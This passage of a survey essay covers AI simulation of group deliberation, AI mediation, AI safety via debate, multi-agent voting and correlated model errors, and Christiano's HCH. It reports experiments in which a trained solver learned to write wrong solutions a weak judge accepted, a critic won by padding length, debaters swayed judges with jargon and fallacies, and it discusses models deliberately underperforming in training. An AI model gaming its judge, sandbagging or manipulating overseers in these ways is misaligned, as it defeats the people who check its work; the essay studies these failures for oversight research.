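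These limits weaken some findings more than others. The short discussion is a good reason not to expect the agents to match the panel's final opinion, but it can't explain why five models were wrong before the discussion began. The thin profiles might explain those errors. Neither limit explains why agents reached the same final opinions whether they deliberated together or alone. A longer discussion or a reasoning model might change that result, so the monologue test is worth repeating with both.

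We can't say how much more the agents relied on private reflection than people do, because nobody knows how the Shin-Kori panel would have changed if its members had spent three days writing down their thoughts alone. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that begins to separate the effects of private reflection from those of discussion in people. Before a three-person discussion, participants either reflect with the help of an AI, reflect alone in writing, or watch an unrelated video.

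Other tests are consistent with the general result. All five models that Wali and Tayyab tested failed to reproduce how people's hostility changed at America in One Room. The best evidence of closer agreement comes from *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing 107 topics. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on a six-point scale before and after chatting with the other three in turn. The researchers then built an agent for each participant from that person's demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first public post.

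The spread of private opinions, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.10 in the human groups and by 0.34 in groups of agents running on a small Llama model. Training the model on what people in other groups had said at each point in their discussions reduced the fall to 0.06. Training also helped on topics that were not in the training data, and it helped two other small models.

In one example, a participant thought that mainstream news organizations were biased and controlled by billionaires. The untrained agent said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. The trained agent finished where it had started, and the participant finished roughly where they had started.

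These results suggest that over-agreement partly results from how developers train assistants, and that records of real discussions can correct it. But people's opinions changed little in these half-hour sessions, so a model could improve a good deal just by learning to change its opinions less. A simple equation in which each agent averages its opinion with its partners' also predicted convergence well. Some errors in individual changes of opinion remained.

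Chuang and colleagues also found that untrained agents responded too strongly to their partners, which seems to contradict Jang's finding that agents discount their peers. Both findings could be true of different models and prompts. Some of the apparent response to partners may also have been drift. If all the agents move toward the same middle position, those with extreme views will usually move toward their partners, whether or not their partners influence them.

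Developers could probably extend this training from half-hour chats to weekend panels, but not to idealized discussions, of which there are no records.

### Finding arguments that people have missed

Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use for simulated discussions, finding arguments and perspectives for people to consider. An argument can be worth hearing even if the model is wrong about how many people would accept it. But this use needs different evidence. If the aim is to prepare someone to hear every side, the evidence should show that the model produces the arguments people actually make, including the unusual ones.

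*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with writers the New York Times had invited to debate 195 questions. Within a debate, 65 percent of the writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3 percent of the models'. When asked for a varied set of essays, a typical model produced about half of the writers' distinct arguments, and the five models combined produced 74 percent. Together they produced nearly all the arguments made by several writers but only 68 percent of those made by a single writer.

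One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. When they were not asked for variety, all five models recommended basic hygiene without neurotic sterility. When asked, most added that washing hands saves lives. Only one model made an argument like that of the writer who discussed religious purification as a search for the sacred. The models also raised points that no writer had made, such as that sterile habits isolate people. These points may be good ones, since a few writers cannot cover every argument on a subject.

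A group of simulated citizens is useful for collecting common arguments but can't be relied on to produce rare ones. The rare ones matter a great deal to an idealized reasoner, because she has probably heard the common ones already. Using several models and asking real people both help to find them.

People can also benefit from a model's list without any simulation of the public. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that joins a small online group, identifies arguments nobody has raised and asks whether the group has considered one. In two randomized experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes, with or without the bot. The bot broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI. The researchers had based the arguments on survey responses and written the explanations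 themselves, so the bot's success doesn't show that a model could supply equally good material on its own.

### Mediating between people

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, uses models to find common ground among people's own opinions. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who emphasized the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members then vote on the leading drafts and write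 criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest: *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements.

The second model is a learned approximation of each participant, and the system depends on it heavily. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election, which relies on this model, contributed most to the statements' popularity. But the model only has to predict whether someone who has just written down an opinion will like a paragraph about the same question. That person then ranks the real drafts and can criticize the winner, so an error that would go unnoticed in a simulated panel comes to light within minutes.

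A mediator that searches for wide agreement could also favor bland statements or the majority's view. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements represented majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight than that. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), however, support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. These findings are compatible, because a statement can include the minority's concerns and still draw people toward the majority. Another critic, Volpe, argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

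Volpe's objection matters for anyone who would treat the group's statement as a step toward its idealized view. Group members mostly respond to a model's summary, not to one another. They may converge because they have understood each other's reasons or because the summary is well written, and high endorsement fits both explanations. One way to investigate is to compare the model's influence with a real panel's. *DeliberationBench* (2026) sets out such a test. People are randomly assigned to discuss a policy topic with one of six models, and their attitude changes are compared with those of participants in earlier deliberative polls.

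A panel can be unrepresentative even if its mediator is fair. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. The reluctance was greatest among people who were already skeptical of AI. If they stay away, the panel will underrepresent their views, and no method of combining the other participants' opinions can recover what they would have said.

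## Debate before a judge

A mediator's statement can win wide agreement without being true. For questions with right answers, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge who is much less able than either of them. An idealized reasoner would weigh every argument before answering. Irving and colleagues hoped that an ordinary person could reach the same answer by following a single line of argument, as long as two strong opponents had chosen it.

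### How the game works

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which of them said more that was true and useful. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a debater who plays as well as possible will be honest, because a capable opponent would expose any dishonesty.

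Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but she can infer that those arguments were no better than the ones she heard, because each debater would have used a better argument if one existed.

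To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, H can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI supplies a solution, H can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. An opponent who looks for flaws extends its reach further, and so does each additional reply. Alice can win the debate about a question q if

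∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, she can make an opening statement x₀ such that she has a good answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until H decides in her favor. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

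Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she is lying about. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
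|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many for anyone to check, would take a hundred rounds.

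### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally.
- The judge applies H without error, and whoever sets up the debate can choose an H that suits the problem.
- The question has a definite yes-or-no answer.

Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with real people and models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't show that humans could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, because it leaves out learning. Optimal debaters would be honest, but training may not produce optimal debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate training could limit how often a model's outputs are misaligned, but only if the model doesn't deliberately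 underperform during training.

Human judges also differ from H. The online essay *Intuition* points out that debate can't break down the judge's own assessment of the final statement. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles may recognize a dangerous one at a glance without being able to explain how. If she debates before a layperson, there may be no short series of statements that ends in something the layperson can see for himself.

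Averaging the verdicts of several judges can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that the judges all tend to make. A debater can learn to steer the dispute toward questions that people reliably get wrong. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies such errors as a weak point of debate and discusses how to make a protocol less vulnerable to them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

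In the game about primes, Bob always knows which half contains the lie, but a real debater might know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in debates between people, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, but she can still make the argument.

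When Bob can't find a flaw in Alice's argument, a judge who sides with Alice lets her win with false arguments, while a judge who sides with Bob lets him defeat any true argument that is too long to check. The debaters could write out every step in a form that people can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the result can be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

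*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The larger the error she correctly identifies, the greater her reward. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a human's judgment.

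A debater can't benefit from a flaw in her own argument that she can't find. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, all of which must be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 99 percent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Alice has to find a subclaim on which he is badly wrong, but she will probably pick a true one, where his error is only 0.01. If she hides the next flaw in the same way, his error in the following round will be about 0.0001.

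Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power than the prover does.

The drawback is that an honest argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that a majority do, which gives ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favorable, one mistake overturns the claim, and ρ is 50. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100.

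Chains of reasoning are common in mathematics and philosophy. Railton relies on one when he hopes to get from a person to her fully informed self through many small changes. An honest prover who has only fragile arguments for a true claim will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right. That is reasonable for medical evidence, but it rules out much of the reasoning people would want an idealized thinker to do.

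The estimator also needs a lot of computing power. In the general proof, the required computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee that a dishonest prover earns little holds on average over many questions, so the prover might still win on a particular one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. In its protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If a majority don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has more than a one in four chance of catching a lie by picking a paper at random. The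 chance falls to about one in a thousand if the argument has five such levels, so Bob would need thousands of debates to be confident of catching her.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment as a black box, relying on people's judgments but not on how they reach them. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

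### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In most of the early experiments, the debaters had more information than the judge because they could read something the judge couldn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model with access to the story defended different answers, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the consultant. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

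| Judge | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

People improved by 28 points in total, 18 from the consultant, when nobody was arguing the other side, and ten from adding an opponent. The models improved by only six points with the consultant and another 22 with the opponent. People were apparently much better at learning the truth from one unreliable expert.

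Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by selecting the arguments that a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants. The result supports the claim that lies are harder to defend, at least when a judge can rely on genuine quotations.

A model that had the story answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 76 percent for a judge that saw only the debate. So the experiment mostly measured how well a judge can get information from people or programs that have it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study with human debaters and hidden texts, cautions that debate may work differently when the debaters reason better than the judge, or when the question is political or ethical.

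Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate was better than consultancy on all nine tasks. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer without help.

The consultant is an easy baseline for debate to beat because it defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer will be right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer. Judges then believed it about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, judges accepted slightly fewer right choices but rejected many more wrong ones.

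### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both the hidden text and the forced dishonesty. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the strong model defended its solution but had no critic.

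The critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

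In the experiment, a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This matters more for the theory than the other finding, because each exchange in the game about primes brings the dispute closer to a step that the judge can check. The judge in this experiment mainly benefited from a second opinion by a model that knew more.

More exchanges may matter in training, where a model can learn to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. They used the right answers only to measure its accuracy. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept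 rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3 percent.

The lack of a decline matters more than the small two-point difference at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The solver exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for this. In early runs with no length limit, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every debate by writing more and more. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which they admit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

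### People as judges

Newer experiments with human judges use stronger debaters. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

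Judges chose the true claim 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Among those who talked to a single consultant, accuracy changed from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive because the judges started below chance. Tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy to 50 percent, giving them more than half of that gain. Other participants, who answered a question about a related claim after the debate, scored 58.4 percent, which was not reliably better than chance.

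Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate with one another, but this left their accuracy at about 62 percent.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer mistakes for the debates to correct and more chances for the judges to be misled.

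*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win through style. Two models accused different suspects in a detective story with a known solution, and 369 people each judged one debate. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or early repetition of a favorable point. Overall, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person.

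The researchers kept only debates in which the change of style had swayed at least one AI judge, so jargon probably has less effect on average. But training selects arguments in much the same way, because a debater rewarded for winning will keep whatever style works. Both sides can use that style, so debate favors the truth only if an opponent can expose the trick and the judge notices.

### Copies that discuss without a judge

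Researchers also use "debate" for a method without a judge, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The final answer is usually the most common one. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They proved that, under certain assumptions, each copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

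Suppose each of five agents gives a weight of 3 to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one, so each has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. After everyone has answered, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it, including itself. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the chance of a correct answer stays at 60 percent. If four answers are right, the chance rises to 70 percent, and if only two are, it falls to 50 percent. Over many questions, these gains and losses cancel out, and the average chance remains 60 percent.

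A vote helps. If the five agents make their errors independently, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time before any discussion. One round of discussion lowers this to about 67 percent because it makes the agents more alike.

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when five copies of a model answered questions from seven standard tests. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The debate results also come from a final vote.

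| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

The theorem assumes that agents only count answers, giving a careful proof no more weight than a guess. It also assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. An agent that could recognize a good argument would break the first assumption. To test how much this could help, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which agents never abandoned a right answer. Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9 percent. No real agent could follow this rule, since it requires knowing which answers are right. But an agent might come close on problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

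Later work looks for realistic conditions under which the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that discussion raises expected accuracy if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that training agents to criticize what they read can have the same effect if their criticism tends to favor the truth. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), a small Qwen model gained almost nothing from discussion compared with voting, while a newer one gained steadily. Discussion can therefore help despite the theorem, but only if something in it favors right answers.

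In a discussion among AI judges, the majority can win over the minority. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges discuss each debate, after instructing some to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. When all three were copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up the true belief's side 25.8 percent of the time and the false belief's side 17.7 percent of the time. Discussion improved accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven different judges, drawn from several models and given different personas, but not in panels of seven copies. An idealized person consulting perfect copies of herself would have the same difficulty, since copies tend to share mistakes.

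### When nobody has the answer

The researchers in all these experiments knew the right answers, so they could score the judges. On such questions, the evidence supports the modest claim that a limited judge makes fewer mistakes with help from a critic who knows more, as long as the judge checks what the critic says. The claim that honesty wins when both sides argue as well as possible is still only a theorem about ideal debaters.

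Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate is most needed where there is no answer key, as in open-ended research and value judgments, but they have not tested it there. Researchers could test some of these cases at greater expense. For example, they could have laypeople judge a debate about a long report and compare their verdicts with those of experts who had spent a week reading it.

Moral questions are harder to test. Suppose two debaters argue before a judge about whether it is wrong to eat beef. The argument might come down to how a particular farm treats its cattle, which an inspector could check. But if it comes down to whether the pleasure of eating beef can justify the animals' suffering, the judge has only her own moral judgment to consult. In the game about primes, the factors of 15 don't depend on who checks them or what they checked before, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found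 that even philosophers judge moral cases differently depending on which they see first. A debater can choose the order and could win this way without making a false statement, so the opponent might find nothing to refute.

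## Dividing a question among many copies

In Christiano's HCH, a person divides a question herself and gives the parts to copies of herself, whereas in a debate two opponents choose which part the judge looks at. A huge number of copies can each think for an hour, so nobody has to reflect for a century. The idea relies on a claim about competence, that many short pieces of thinking can add up to an answer no copy could have reached alone. It also relies on a claim about character, that a system of honest and careful copies will itself be honest and careful.

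### From HCH to a system someone could build

*Humans consulting HCH* defines HCH by describing a person with a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what she would do if someone asked her. The imitated person has the same machine, so she can ask further imitations of herself, and so on. Christiano considered this the best available precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a "pretty problematic" one.

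Suppose the electrician from Leeds has an hour to decide whether a fuel tax is fair. He asks who pays most of it, what the money pays for, and whether another tax could raise as much. Each question goes to a copy of him with its own hour and its own machine. The copy working out who pays might ask how far people in the countryside drive. Eventually the questions are small enough for the copies to answer without asking anyone. Each copy sends its answer back to whoever asked, and the electrician spends the rest of his hour weighing the three he receives. Each copy sees only its own question and the answers to the questions it asked.

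Nobody can build perfect imitations, so Christiano also defines a realizable version, HCHᴾ, as "P's prediction of humans consulting HCHᴾ", where P is a prediction algorithm. If P is a language model, the electrician's machine now gives the model's guess about what he would answer if he had the same machine.

The electrician now consults a machine that makes mistakes, which affects how he uses the answers as well as how accurate they are. If he is sensible, he will ask important questions twice and distrust surprising answers. P therefore has to predict a more suspicious man than the one in HCH.

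P can also predict him perfectly and still be wrong about the tax. Suppose he passes his question on unchanged and repeats whatever the machine tells him. If P predicts that he will call the tax fair, he hears "fair" and says "fair", and the same happens with "unfair". Either prediction is accurate because he repeats it, though nobody has thought about the tax. HCH has the same problem if every copy passes the question on, so the definition helps only if the person does some of the work at each step.

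Christiano pointed out that HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P, and was unsure whether it would be as capable. P may have learned chemistry that the electrician doesn't know, and a faithful prediction of his answers would leave it out. In another version, an algorithm produces the answer that the person would score highest with the system's help. Christiano thought this version would probably match the algorithm's abilities, but it rewards the algorithm for pleasing the person. He saw a general tension, since a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

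### A tree with 364 questions

Suppose every copy asks three subquestions and the tree has five levels below the original question. The number of questions is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that all 364 are right is 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6 percent.

The obvious remedy is to ask three copies each question and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, the majority is wrong with probability

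3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the chance that the whole tree is right rises to about 90 percent. If all three copies always make the same mistakes, the vote changes nothing. The table adds a case in between, where one error in ten is a mistake that every copy makes. It shows the chance, in percent, that all 364 answers are right.

| Errors that all copies share | One copy per question | Majority of three | Unlimited copies |
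|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 90 | 100 |
| One in ten | 2.6 | 64 | 69 |
| All | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Even a small share of common errors limits what voting can achieve. The calculation understates reliability in one respect, because the final answer can be right even if some of the 364 are wrong. A slip about rural driving may not affect whether the tax is fair, and the copy that receives an absurd answer may notice. Debate is another way to catch such errors. But the calculation also overstates reliability by assuming that the copies asked the right subquestions.

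The independent case can occur in practice. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. A separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini made each move, knowing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For every move, the system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of all the others. If each sample is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of completing s moves without error is

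(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

For a 20-disk puzzle and p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four gives 99 percent. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was higher than 0.99, and with a lead of three the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

Voting worked because the model's errors were mostly random slips. When Meyerson and colleagues tested the same 10,000 moves twice, the model got no move wrong both times. They also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning that led several samples to the same mistake. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The agents had the strategy in their prompts, so the experiment shows that they could reliably carry out a plan but doesn't test whether they could find one.

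### How often models make the same mistake

Voting selects the most common answer, so if a model usually misunderstands a question, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the voters' shared circumstances make each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

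Copies of a single model often give the same answer, even when it is wrong. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models vote on behalf of simulated voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not detectably change its errors for the group it represented worst. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), some difficult science questions got the same unanimous wrong answer every time the test was repeated.

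Perfect imitations of one person would be even worse, because identical copies in identical situations give identical answers. The person at the top of an HCH tree can avoid this by varying the situation, for example by showing two copies the trolley cases in different orders. But if the copies' judgments differ, she still has to decide which to believe.

A developer can also try to get independent votes by using models from different companies, but the evidence for this is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but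 so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

The same pattern appears among recent leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. To express what such a correlation costs, Hossain and colleagues use

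effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges at 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand judges would be worth about ten.

This number measures how impressed we should be when the judges agree, but it doesn't predict how accurate their vote will be. The majority of the three models was right 93.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the 92 percent average for a single model. On other tasks, a vote did worse than the best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went against that model.

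People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A crowd of people may therefore gain more from voting than a crowd of models that imitate them.

Some shared errors occur because models have learned the same convention. In one chemistry problem described in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the energy of a reaction per mole when the expected answer was per gram. An observer who saw only their agreement would have taken it as strong evidence that the answer was correct.

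Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, although adding the less accurate small models can lower the accuracy of the vote. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write, by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Whether two models' texts had similar meanings made almost no difference to how many errors they shared.

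*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between open models of different families to calculate how much majority voting would help a model that is right 80 percent of the time. Even with unlimited voters, the majority would make 21 to 90 percent as many errors as a single model, so the error rate would fall from 20 percent to between about 4 and 18 percent. A tree of 364 questions needs much greater reliability than that, so the competence claim is only safe for questions that a single copy already gets right nearly every time.

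### A whole that none of its parts understands

Yudkowsky's main objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* is that if a system can understand something that none of its parts do, the parts' good character may have no influence on what the system does. This objection would remain even if no copy ever made a mistake. He illustrates it with the philosopher John Searle's story of an English speaker in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room produces good Chinese, although the person in it understands none. Searle used the story to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky's point is instead that the person can't even make the room order the food she likes, because she doesn't know which characters are about food.

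Yudkowsky calls Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He imagines a tree of copies who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the evening. He asks how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. A second derivative can be explained by comparing it to acceleration, but this method has no such everyday comparison. Yudkowsky suspects that the copies could only invent it by carrying out the steps of some larger program that they did not understand. They would then be unable to tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

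Christiano agrees that good parts can carry out a harmful computation, but he does not think this happens by default. He replies that "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and attributes it to specific optimization pressures. A thousand clerks who each add up one column of figures don't start conspiring, because nothing in their work selects for it. His plan is to start with weak agents free of harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

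Yudkowsky's most worrying case has such a pressure. In it, the tree grows so large that it amounts to a search for whatever answer the copies will approve of. He expects a powerful search to find ways of manipulating the copies, since people with a day to think "are not secure systems". Christiano accepts that this would mean going "back to square one". He thinks his real disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much thinking can be divided into parts without a dangerous search, and he wanted to settle it with experiments.

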